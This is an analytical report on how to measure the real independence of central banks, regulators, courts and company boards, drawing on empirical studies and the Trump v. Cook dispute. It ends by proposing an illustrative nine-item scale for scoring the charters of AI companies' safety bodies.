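Some evidence suggests that compliance lengthens tenures. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by the political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik that governors affiliated with the party in power stay longer. Earlier research had found that populist governments were more likely to put pressure on central banks. *Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, examines whether they also dismiss governors early more often. In annual data for around 60 countries from 1996 to 2018, populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor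 before the end of the legal term. One explanation in the paper is that the pressure works, so governments don't need to replace anyone. Dismissal is also risky, because it can alarm investors and provoke resistance. The data can't rule out a simpler explanation, that many central banks withstood the pressure and their governors kept their jobs anyway.

Turnover is still useful evidence despite this objection, but high turnover is stronger evidence of submission than low turnover is of independence. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of independent central banks and 60% of submissive ones have low turnover. An observer who starts out thinking that a bank is equally likely to be either should raise the probability of independence from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 57% on finding low turnover, and lower it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 33% on finding high turnover.

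### Asking specialists

One way to learn about a governor who never leaves is to ask people who know the bank. Cukierman and colleagues sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists at various central banks, and received enough answers to code 23 countries for the 1980s. They combined the answers into seven variables:

| What the questionnaire covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Limits on lending to the government in practice | 0.20 |
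| Whether the bank grants subsidised credit, as a development bank does | 0.20 |
| Targets for the money stock and interest rates | 0.15 |
| Actual priority of price stability | 0.15 |
| How far the governor's tenure overlaps with that of the political authorities | 0.10 |
| Who wins conflicts between bank and government | 0.10 |
| Who decides the bank's budget, senior salaries and use of profits | 0.10 |

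The question about conflicts directly addresses the difference between the two invented banks. A bank scores 1 if some clear cases ended in its favour, 0 if the government always wins, and 0.5 otherwise. Bank A would score 1 and Bank B would score 0, but because the question has a weight of 0.10, this would separate their total scores by only a tenth of a point. Several of the other variables are about inflation policy more than freedom from the government, which is also a problem with the legal index.

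West Germany had the highest questionnaire score, 1.00, and Ethiopia had the lowest, 0.13, but both had a governor turnover rate of only 0.10 in the 1980s. Costa Rica had the second-highest questionnaire score, 0.81, but a turnover rate of 0.40, well above the threshold. Across the countries with both measures, the rank correlation between the questionnaire and turnover was 0.07. Two good measures of the same thing should agree more closely, so either at least one is inaccurate or they capture different aspects of independence.

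The questionnaire has weaknesses. The specialists were not a random sample, they worked at central banks, and they may have disagreed about what counted as a "moderately tight" limit on lending. Cukierman and colleagues thought the results probably contained more noise than their legal index, but also more information about actual practice. The questionnaire was most useful for spotting large differences between law and practice.

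### Counting reported pressure

Another approach is to measure attempts at influence. In a study published in 2021, the economist Carola Binder used market-intelligence reports to record political pressure on 118 central banks in the 2010s. According to a summary by Bolhuis and colleagues, she found that an increase in reported pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. This approach can detect a campaign against a governor who stays in office, such as Donald Trump's repeated threats to fire Jerome Powell, his own appointee as Federal Reserve chair, after the Fed raised interest rates in 2018.

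A count of reported pressure doesn't measure whether a bank gave in. A minister might publicly criticise Bank A eleven times because private requests had failed, while another minister gets what they want from Bank B with a phone call. The count would then make Bank B look more independent. It would also overstate independence in countries that get little attention from analysts, or where journalists are afraid to report a quarrel.

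Archives can reveal private contacts, though usually long afterwards. Ioannidou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Drechsel, which found that 92% of the meetings it examined between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials were with the Fed's chair. This suggests that presidents think the chair is the official most worth influencing, although a meeting is not necessarily an attempt at influence. Counts of meetings or critical remarks also miss some forms of pressure. In Greece, prosecutors brought a case against the wife of the central bank governor, Yannis Stournaras, and many people saw it as an attempt to make him resign. The court acquitted her after many years.

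### Scoring appointments

A government that controls who becomes governor may not need to pressure them later, so Ioannidou and colleagues measured independence when governors are appointed. They count an appointment as politically motivated if it favours a candidate likely to be more loyal to the executive than to the central bank's mandate. An earlier draft with the same title (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) covered 316 appointments in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. The 2025 version covers 317 and uses a simpler index of three yes-or-no criteria.

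The first criterion is the appointee's ties to the executive. The researchers used biographies to check whether each appointee's most recent job was in the executive branch, whether they shared the ruling party's ideology, and whether they had relatives in the ruling party or coalition. About 44% of appointees had none of these ties and counted as independent. Ideological ties were the most common, at 45%, followed by employment at 27% and family at 3%.

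For the second criterion, the researchers searched major English-language newspapers for articles published within three months of each appointment. Two reviewers collected and checked the articles independently, and a third resolved their differences. An appointment failed if the coverage suggested that politicians had made it to undermine the bank's independence or influence its policies. Of the appointments, 62.5% passed.

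The third criterion comes from a survey of academic economists, excluding anyone who had worked for a central bank. In February 2020 the researchers wrote to 587 of them, about ten per country, and 262 replied. Each expert said whether a governor was politically independent when appointed, with "I do not know" as an option. The researchers subtracted the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers, divided by the total number of responses, and counted the governor as independent if the result was above zero. A governor could therefore pass without a majority of "yes" answers. For example, two "yes" answers, one "no" and two "I do not know" give (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2, which is a pass. Overall, 61% of governors passed.

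The index is the average of the three criteria. A finance minister who moves straight to the central bank fails on ties, but if the press and the experts see no political motive, the score is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The mean was 0.55 across the 274 governors with data on every criterion. A stricter version counts governors as independent only if they fail none of the criteria, so the finance minister would score zero. By this measure, 32% of the 317 appointments were independent. A third version uses principal component analysis to weight the underlying criteria so that the index captures as much of their variation as possible. It correlates at 0.91 with the simple average, so the choice between these two matters little.

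The three criteria correlate only moderately with one another, from 0.27 between experts and ties to 0.42 between press and ties. Three imperfect sources are useful together if their errors are unrelated, but journalists and academics may both rely on the same biography. The survey also asked experts in 2020 to remember how a governor looked when appointed, possibly thirty years earlier. Knowing how the governor behaved in office may well colour that memory, which could explain part of the agreement between experts' views of governors at appointment and their views with hindsight.

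Other checks don't depend on memory. When an appointment is announced, investors have to judge the new governor without knowing what will happen. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with government bond returns 0.12% higher over an 11-day window around the announcement. It was also associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower during the governor's tenure, though Ioannidou and colleagues point out that governments may make more political appointments when inflation is already high. The 2024 draft also compared its index with early departures, but that version of the index already contained some information about turnover because it took account of whether the previous governor had been forced to resign.

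Even a well-measured tie can weaken after the appointment, because a governor's tie to the appointing government may not extend to the next one. Stournaras moved from finance minister to central bank governor in 2014, which counts as a tie to the executive, but he later became the apparent target of the pressure described above. The same data also bear on the separate question of whether governments make more such appointments after a reform strengthens the law.

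### The IMF working paper on governor transitions

Bolhuis and colleagues classify changes of central bank governor by why the old governor left and why the successor was chosen. They collected all 132 changes between 2000 and 2024 at 28 central banks, 11 in advanced economies and 17 in emerging markets. They classified a change as routine if it followed clear rules and the news mentioned neither displeasure with the old governor nor political favour towards the new one. For the rest, all three researchers read the news coverage independently. They set aside departures over personal scandals, such as Hildebrand's, and classified those driven by short-term political considerations as politically motivated.

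By this method, 50 of the 132 changes (38%) were politically motivated: 45 of 93 in emerging markets and 5 of 39 in advanced economies. Eleven countries had no politically motivated changes. Governors who left in a political transition had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Terms of those lengths imply turnover rates of 0.29 and 0.16, which fall on either side of the 1992 threshold, so the threshold seems about right on average. For any one country, the share of political transitions is as uncertain as the turnover rate, because there are fewer than five transitions per country.

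The paper then estimates what happens after a transition, using monthly data for 26 of the countries. In simplified form, the equation is

Δₕy = βᴾ·P + βᴺ·N + country effect + month effect + controls + error,

where Δₕy is the change in an outcome, such as inflation, over the h months after the announcement, for h up to 24. P is 1 for a political transition and N is 1 for a routine one, and both are 0 in months without a transition. The controls include recent inflation, growth, exchange rates and short-term interest rates, since a government might replace a governor because the economy was already changing. βᴾ is then the extra change that follows a political transition, compared with countries that had no transition in the period.

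After political transitions, short-term interest rates fell, both in nominal terms and after subtracting expected inflation. Actual and expected inflation rose, and growth increased temporarily. Interest rates did not change notably after routine transitions. These results roughly match the prediction of the temptation argument for central bank independence, though the inflation estimates are very imprecise.

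The effects were strongest when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. In those cases, forecasts of inflation five years ahead rose by about one percentage point over two years, relative to a weighted combination of similar countries without a transition. Forecasts stayed about the same after political appointments of orthodox governors. This comparison deserves some caution because the researchers classified each governor's views using newspaper articles from the whole term, which they gathered with a language model. Governors who presided over high inflation may have seemed more unorthodox in that coverage.

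Transitions provide no evidence about a bank where a compliant governor stays in office. But this study also uses professional economists' forecasts to estimate how governors behave between transitions. When forecasters expected inflation to be one percentage point higher, they expected a governor from a routine transition to set interest rates 0.73 points higher, and a politically chosen governor to set them about 0.50 points higher. Researchers could in principle estimate this response for any governor with enough published forecasts, including one who had served for twenty years without a public quarrel. A weak response would not prove submission, because a governor may sincerely believe that low interest rates are the right policy.

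## Whether legal independence predicts actual independence

If charters constrain the people they apply to, bodies with high legal scores should behave more independently. Researchers have tested this on central banks, regulators, courts and company boards. They compare a legal score with signs of independent behaviour, such as low turnover, or with results that independence ought to bring, such as low inflation. Legal scores usually match these measures poorly, and sometimes a higher score goes with less independence in practice.

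One possible explanation for the apparent mismatch between law and practice is that the rule of law is weak, so people in power ignore the charter. Legal scores should then predict behaviour well only where courts are strong. Another is that people in power obey the charter but fill the protected posts with allies. The mismatch should then appear even in countries with strong courts, and may grow when legal protection improves. The last is that law and practice agree fairly well, but the measures are too crude to show it.

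Random measurement errors weaken a correlation. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, or the share of each one's variation that isn't error. Suppose the true correlation between law and practice is 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for a legal index and 0.4 for turnover. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.28. Errors of this size would reduce the correlation by almost half, but not to zero.

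### Central bank laws, turnover and inflation

In the data of Cukierman and colleagues for 1950 to 1989, the rank correlation between the legal index and governor turnover was 0.00 overall, 0.02 among industrial countries and 0.01 among developing ones. If the laws worked as written, the correlation should have been clearly negative. With about 70 countries, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of zero is roughly −0.23 to 0.23. Allowing for the reliabilities assumed above, the true correlation could be as strong as −0.41. The result therefore rules out a close link between law and turnover, but not a moderate one.

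Longer legal terms were associated with lower turnover, but the regression explained only 7% of the variation. The correlation between the legal index and the questionnaire on actual practice was 0.33 in industrial countries and 0.06 in developing ones. This difference is weak evidence because only ten industrial countries had questionnaire scores.

The paper's best-known result concerns inflation. To keep a few countries with extreme inflation from dominating the results, Cukierman and colleagues used D = π/(1 + π), where π is the inflation rate. D is the share of its value that money loses in a year, so inflation of 100% gives a D of 0.5. They estimated how D varied with the legal index and with turnover, treating each country in each decade as one observation. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 counts as statistically significant.

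| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 79 | 135 |
| Effect on D of raising the legal index from 0 to 1 | −0.06 (t = −2.54) | 0.01 (t = 0.11) |
| Effect on D of one more change of governor a year | −0.08 (t = −1.81) | 0.28 (t = 4.80) |

West Germany's legal score in the 1980s was 0.52 higher than Norway's. The estimate for industrial countries implies that this difference lowers D by 0.03, or a little over three percentage points of inflation. In developing countries, doubling the turnover rate from 0.2 to 0.4 raises D by 0.056, enough to raise inflation from 11% to 18%. Turnover has an unexpected negative sign in industrial countries because of Iceland, which had the group's highest inflation and lowest turnover. Without Iceland, the turnover effect disappears and the legal effect becomes stronger.

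Cukierman and colleagues suggested that industrial countries may have a stronger norm of obeying the law, which fits the explanation that the rule of law is weaker elsewhere. Two of their other results fit that explanation less well. Low turnover of governors might be a sign that a government respects its central bank law, but in developing countries with low turnover the legal index still did not predict inflation. In industrial countries, the result came entirely from the limits on lending to the government, and the provisions on the governor, policy and objectives contributed nothing significant. Those three kinds of provision are the ones with counterparts in the charter of an AI safety body, so the most cited evidence that central bank laws work is little help in judging whether such a charter would.

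High turnover of central bank governors in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and high inflation also predicted higher turnover. Cukierman and colleagues called this a vicious circle, in which inflation damages the central bank's reputation and makes its governor easier to replace.

Many later studies repeated the comparison with inflation. A meta-regression pools such studies and tests whether their results depend on their methods. It can also detect publication bias, which arises when journals prefer significant results and null results go unpublished. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found significant publication bias, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation. They concluded that the choice of index did not explain why the studies' results differed. An earlier version of the paper, also using 59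 studies, reported a significant relationship in the rich countries of the OECD, but one that was sensitive to the index and the period. The effect in rich countries fits the rule-of-law explanation, but the two versions reached different conclusions about whether the index matters, which is a reason for caution.

*Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Iwasaki and Uegaki, 2015) pooled 282 estimates and found that greater independence went with lower inflation, both in formerly communist countries and elsewhere. According to *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025), Iwasaki and Uegaki later extended the work to 294 estimates and, after checking for publication bias, found evidence of a genuine effect only in the formerly communist countries. This fits poorly with the rule-of-law explanation, since courts in many of those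 countries were weaker than courts in Western Europe.

Even if legal independence does correlate with low inflation, the law may not be the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* describes the objection that an influential group of voters who dislike inflation may cause both. Governments with such voters would pass strict central bank laws, but would also avoid inflation without those laws. Copying the law into a place without such voters would then achieve little.

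Attempts to deal with this problem have reached different conclusions. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation Using Longitudinal Targeted* (2020) models how a country's economic history affects both its laws and its inflation, and does not find strong support for the claim that years of independence lower inflation. Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence* reports that an official of the European Central Bank concludes from reforms in 155 countries that independence has been beneficial. That conclusion may be right, but the bank has an obvious interest in it.

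Ioannidou and colleagues compared the two kinds of independence in a 2023 version of their paper. They first reproduced a 1993 result by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, in which countries with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. When they added later years or more countries, that correlation fell close to zero, but inflation remained negatively correlated with their own index of independence, which is based on how political each governor's appointment was. Among countries with an explicit inflation target, legal independence had no correlation with how far inflation strayed from the target, while countries with more independent appointments tended to miss it by less.

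### Appointments after legal reform

If reforms protect a central bank from politicians, governments should appoint more independent governors after the reforms than before. Ioannidou and colleagues tested this in the 2025 version by relating the appointment index to Romelli's legal index. Without controls, an increase in the legal index from 0 to 1 was associated with an appointment score 0.135 lower. When they compared each country only with itself over time and controlled for political conditions and the governor's background, the same increase was associated with a score 0.063 higher. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The results were similar for the part of the legal index that covers the appointment, term and dismissal of governors and boards.

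Weak rule of law cannot be the whole explanation, because there was no relationship between legal and actual independence in developed countries either. It may still explain part of the mismatch. On average, the legal score exceeded the appointment score by 0.14 in developing countries and by 0.06 in developed ones. The excess was largest in Bolivia and Venezuela, while in the United Kingdom and Australia the appointment score was well above the legal one.

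The researchers then looked at the period after each country first gave its central bank independence in setting policy. In the simplest model, the slope linking legal protection of governors to independent appointments fell by 1.874. A country that raised its protection score by 0.1 after the reform would therefore have an appointment score about 0.19 lower than the earlier relationship would predict. The slope became negative, so the better the law protected governors, the more political their appointments were.

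This is the clearest evidence that governments use appointments to evade legal independence. A government that can no longer give its central bank orders has more reason to care who runs it, and if it can't dismiss the governor either, the appointment is its main chance to influence policy. The pattern was weaker while countries were joining the European Union or under an IMF programme, when outsiders were watching. Although appointments varied with legal protection, the average appointment score worldwide was fairly stable from 1985 to 2020. Countries also tended to pass several reforms together, so the data cannot show which one prompted governments to choose allies.

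Bad measurement is a less convincing explanation here. The appointment index is probably not mostly noise, because a one-standard-deviation increase in it went with a 32% lower risk that the governor would leave early. Errors in the legal index could also hide a relationship, so the researchers replaced each country's score with a prediction based on reforms in neighbouring countries. They still found no link between law and independent appointments. Regional economic crises might affect both reforms and appointments, so this check isn't conclusive.

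Journalists and academics may also look harder for political motives once a central bank is powerful, which would make appointments after reform seem more political than earlier ones. But the pattern still appeared when the researchers used only the governors' biographical ties to the government, which depend less on impressions.

### Removing a Federal Reserve governor "for cause"

A continuing dispute in the United States is testing the clause that lets the president remove members of the Federal Reserve's board only "for cause". Members serve staggered 14-year terms. A coder applying the CWN anchors to such a seat would give 1.00 for the term and 0.83 for dismissal. In August 2025 President Trump became the first president in the Federal Reserve's 111 years to try to fire a governor. He cited allegations of mortgage fraud against Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. Cook denies the allegations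 and argues that they are a pretext and that Trump wants lower interest rates.

Cook sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office during the lawsuit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, two of the three appeals judges thought she would probably win on both her main claims: that Trump had no legal cause, and that he had not given her a proper chance to answer. The government asked the Supreme Court to let the removal go ahead in the meantime.

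In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against the government by five votes to four. The government had argued that courts could not review a president's judgment of what counts as cause, and that the standard was very low anyway. The majority said this would turn protection for cause into employment at will. Cause must meet a "substantial threshold", they wrote, and depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. But the majority decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook notice of the evidence and an opportunity to respond. They did not decide whether the allegations would amount to cause.

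The administration is now trying to meet the procedural requirement. In October, Trump set up a committee of inquiry and called Cook to a White House hearing in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). The hearing later moved to 14 December. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reported that both sides had asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit until after the hearing and would update the judge in early January. On 17 November, Cook's lawyer said Cook would not attend and called the committee a façade for a decision already made, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported. The committee's three members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose for their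 posts. They may recommend that there is cause to fire Cook, and the courts would then probably have to decide what "cause" means.

So far the clause has worked. Cook kept her seat for more than a year after the president tried to remove her, because she was willing to sue and five justices read "cause" as a real limit. If one of them had voted the other way, she could have lost her seat under the same statute while the case continued. A turnover rate would not reflect this dispute, because nobody has left.

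The Court's other decision that day shows how much a legal score can depend on judges. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, even though the FTC's statute also required cause. A coder would have given the statute 0.83 for dismissal the day before the ruling and should have given it 0 the day after, although Congress had not changed it. For a company's safety body, the equivalent questions are who decides what counts as cause, by what procedure, and whether anyone can challenge the decision in court.

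### Regulatory agencies

Regulators of telecoms, energy, finance and competition are more like AI safety bodies in that they make decisions about particular companies. Fabrizio Gilardi's *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002) adapted the CWN approach to these regulators and scored 33 of them. Gilardi's index covers the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. The index doesn't cover lending rules, so most of it could apply to a committee in a company.

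In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared legal scores like these with actual independence at 16 agencies in Western Europe, using surveys to measure how free each agency was in practice from politicians and from the firms it regulated. Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which tests for necessary and sufficient conditions instead of an average effect, and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Agencies that were independent in practice did not consistently have strong legal protection, and those with strong legal protection were not consistently independent in practice. Other conditions also mattered, including the agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators, and the number of political actors who could block a change in the law.

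Weak rule of law probably doesn't explain the result for these 16 agencies, given the countries they are in. Some may have gained independence through experience and contacts that no statute mentions. With so few cases, though, a handful of inaccurate survey answers could change the result. The finding on age is a reason for caution about bodies as young as the Trust and the SSC.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more favourable conclusion in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They inferred the actual independence of Western European agencies from the appointments of their chief executives. Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure. The strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors with a veto also mattered. Their study supports the view that charters make agencies more independent in practice, and that weak rule of law explains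 some of the cases where they don't.

Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik also studied appointments, in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), and found the reverse. Among more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries, people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more legal independence. This resembles the result for central banks and likewise supports the idea of evasion through appointments. Two careful studies of appointments at similar agencies in the same region therefore disagree, and part of the disagreement must come from how the researchers chose and coded the appointments. This is a measurement problem even if evasion is real.

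### Courts

In *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003), Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt built separate indicators of legal and actual independence for countries' highest courts. The legal indicator includes how judges get their posts and how long they serve. The actual indicator covers whether judges completed their terms, whether their pay kept its value, and whether governments carried out their rulings. In a sample of 57 countries, only actual independence was associated with faster economic growth.

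This evidence about the gap between law and practice is indirect, because growth has many causes, but it suggests that the two indicators measure different things. Weak rule of law is a natural explanation, since the sample includes countries at very different levels of development, though the study doesn't rule out others.

James Melton and Tom Ginsburg found in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014) that, of the constitutional provisions they examined, only the rules on selecting and removing judges increased independence in practice, and only in combination. An index that adds up provisions would miss this effect, and its total can fail to predict behaviour even when some of its components do. Bad measurement therefore explains part of the gap between legal and actual independence here.

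In *Judicial Independence in the EU: A Puzzle* (2020), Jerg Gutmann and Voigt found that citizens considered the courts less independent in member states with more formal safeguards for judges. They used the European Commission's Justice Scoreboard, which compares the member states' courts. Political explanations and differences between legal systems did not account for the pattern. Cultural traits explained it better, since countries where people generally trust one another tended to have courts that were more independent in practice but had fewer formal safeguards.

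People may write detailed protections where they expect interference and omit them where nobody would think of interfering, so the safeguards need not be broken, evaded or badly scored to produce this result. Bad measurement could also contribute, because the study measured independence by what citizens believe, and distrustful people may underrate their courts. Either way, comparing institutions can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It is better to ask what would happen to the same court or company without the safeguard.

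### Company boards

Stock exchanges and courts have long had to decide whether a company director is independent of management. The New York Stock Exchange requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board must find that each of them has no material relationship with the company, and the exchange's rules exclude some people outright. For example, a director does not qualify if they have worked for the company in the past three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, apart from fees for serving on the board. Similar rules cover family members, auditors and firms that do a lot of business with the company.

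Like the narrow items in a legal index, these rules are easy to apply, but they leave out friendship, gratitude and shared background. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have traditionally asked more broadly whether a director could judge the particular matter on its merits. The answer depends partly on which side has the burden of proof. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, two Stanford professors had to prove that they were independent enough to investigate directors with close ties to Stanford, and a Delaware court found that they had not. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, the shareholder who was suing had to prove that directors lacked independence, and the state's supreme court found that friendship and a shared social circle were not enough to disqualify them.

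In 2025 Delaware moved closer to the exchanges' approach. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts now generally presume that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which they are not a party. Overcoming that presumption takes substantial and specific facts. The change makes court rulings easier to predict, but it gives more weight to a test with known gaps.

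In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined whether the boards of large American companies still counted as independent when directors' social ties to the chief executive were considered. They looked for things that directors and the chief executive had in common, such as a university, military service, a home region or a mutual acquaintance. By the conventional test, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. This means that 25 of every 87 boards that passed the conventional test failed the stricter one.

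Boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less, tied their pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace them after poor results. The companies had complied with the exchange's rules, so weak enforcement wasn't the problem. The study mainly supports the explanation that the official test measures independence badly, because it omits relationships that affect how directors act. A shared university is only a rough sign of friendship, but that kind of noise would normally make the differences between boards look smaller than they are.

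*Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, uses a simpler sign of independence, which is whether a director joined before or after the chief executive took office. A chief executive usually has some influence over who joins the board, and new directors may feel loyal as a result. The paper defines co-option as the share of the board appointed after the chief executive took office. It also calculates the share of directors who were both independent by the conventional test and appointed before the chief executive took office.

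A hypothetical board of ten has a chief executive, one other manager and eight directors who pass the exchange's independence test. The other manager and six of the eight joined after the chief executive took office, so the board's co-option is 7/10 = 70%. The board is 80% independent by the conventional measure, but only 20% of its members are both independent and appointed before the chief executive took office. Coles and colleagues found that the share of such members was a better predictor of how well boards monitored management than the conventional measure. As co-option rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and their pay increased without a matching increase in its link to performance.

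This supports evasion through appointments, even if nobody intended to evade anything. Each new director can meet every formal requirement while the board as a whole becomes less willing to challenge the chief executive who helped choose them. Co-option also rises almost automatically the longer a chief executive stays, so part of the pattern may come from successful executives keeping their jobs. At a company whose founder has always been chief executive, nearly every outside director joined later, so co-option is close to 100% whether or not the board is docile. Finding out who actually chose each director is more informative in that case.

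## A scale for scoring the charters of AI safety bodies

Several groups already grade AI companies on governance, but their scorecards barely measure whether a safety body is independent. The central bank indices measure independence, but half of the CWN index concerns lending to governments. A scale for AI safety bodies can borrow from the central bank indices, but it also needs items that are in neither those indices nor the scorecards.

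### What company scorecards already grade

The latest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies from A+ to F, using the judgments of seven outside experts and evidence up to early June. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI received a C, and no other company scored higher than a C−.

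Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing. The fourth concerns company structure and describes both the Trust and the SSC. The entry on the Trust covers who chooses new trustees, the trustees' lack of a financial stake, the directors they elect, and the supermajorities of stockholders that can change the arrangement. It leaves out the trustees' terms, who can remove them, and what staff and money they have. The entry on the SSC gives its place in the foundation and its general role, but not who appoints its members or whether they can stop a release.

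Anthropic's and OpenAI's whistleblowing policies scored almost the same, 5.7 and 5.4 out of 10, so the gap between a B and a C probably comes from the companies' structure, how they have treated employees who raised concerns, or the experts' own priorities. Outsiders can't tell which, because the experts could weight the indicators as they liked and the institute publishes only their average grades.

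The research nonprofit SaferAI grades the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these on 65 weighted criteria. On risk governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and the median company 20%. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

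The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet of SaferAI's criteria with scores from mid-2025, includes two criteria that come close to measuring a safety body's independence. The first is whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk, and the second covers governing bodies outside the board. OpenAI scored 90% on the first and 0% on the second, while Anthropic scored 25% and 75%, so their averages were close, at 45% and 50%. Each criterion makes up only 2.5% of a company's total score.

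These criteria measure whether a body exists more than how good it is, a limit Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They gave OpenAI 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk. That committee is its internal Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it.

On the website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) scores companies on actions they could take to improve safety. One category is planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon, where Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0% in July 2025. A company can plan well without letting anyone overrule its managers, so these scores are weak evidence of independence. The scorecard was last updated in September 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection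 of information.

### What carries over from central banks

The CWN items on the governor transfer easily, because a safety body's members also have someone who appoints them, a term, rules on removal and possible outside interests. The items on who makes monetary policy and who wins a conflict with the government become the question of who decides on a release. The governor items and these two policy items together have about 31% of the weight in the CWN index.

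The item on objectives is better left out because the AI bodies' goals are too vague to score. The central bank's role in drawing up the government's budget has no parallel in a company.

A safety body's power to stop a release is the counterpart to limits on lending to a government. It can block a release that a company under commercial pressure wants, just as the limits block loans that a government wants. In the 1992 data, the limits on lending accounted for the whole link between law and inflation in industrial countries. If the analogy holds, power over releases may matter more than all the rules about members.

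A scale for companies also needs items on amendment, enforcement, resources and information. Because a central bank law is a statute, only a legislature can amend it and courts will apply it, but a company's directors may be able to rewrite a committee's charter at a single meeting. Central banks also employ their own economists and can read published statistics, while a safety body may learn about a model only from the people who want to release it.

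### The nine-item scale

The scale below is illustrative. Nobody has tested whether it predicts how a safety body behaves, and too few such bodies exist to test it soon. Each item has only three anchors because coders of central bank laws have disagreed over finer steps. A charter that falls between two anchors gets the lower score. "Principal" means management, founders or investors.

| Item | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
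|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who appoints members | A principal | A principal has a share in the choice, through a vote, a veto, nominations or required consultation | The members themselves or outsiders, without a principal |
| 2. Term | Under two years or no fixed length, and a principal decides on renewal | Either a term of at least two years or renewal without a principal | Both |
| 3. Removal | A principal can remove members at will | A principal can remove members only for a stated cause, or only with the agreement of others | Only fellow members or a court can remove members |
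| 4. Outside interests and later employment | No ban on a financial stake in the company | A ban on financial stakes and company jobs during service | The same ban, and at least a year's wait before working for the company or its main investors |
| 5. Power over releases | Advice only | Can delay a release or replace the people who decide on it | Can stop a release, and no principal can override the decision |
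| 6. Right to information | Only what management chooses to send | Specified reports or notices | Any document, and access to staff, in time to act |
| 7. Own staff and budget | None | The company pays for staff or advisers but sets the amount | Own staff, and a budget that no principal can cut alone |
| 8. Who can amend the charter without the body's consent | A principal, by an ordinary vote | A supermajority, or a principal after notice to an outside authority or with its approval | Nobody |
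| 9. Who can enforce the charter | Nobody, or only a principal | The body itself, or outsiders who meet a strict test | A public authority or another independent outsider with a clear right to sue |

### The reasons for the items, and ways around them

The scale includes appointment because governments that lose other means of control over a central bank seem to choose allies to run it. A company could let its safety body's members elect their own successors, but only from a list that the chief executive draws up. A coder who read the clause on elections but missed the one on the list would give the charter the top score for appointment.

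The item on terms includes renewal because a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Two years is an arbitrary minimum, but a term of that length should span several product launches. A company could still meet this standard if it set five-year terms but kept the power to dissolve the committee after one year.

Rules on removing members matter most during a dispute. The scale scores removal separately from the term of office, unlike the composite metric of Adrian and colleagues. This shows which protection is missing, but anyone who combines the scores has to account for the link between the two.

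A removal clause can require a cause but define it so loosely that the clause gives little protection. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025) lets Meta remove a trustee once anyone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence or certain other misconduct, even if the accusation has not been proven.

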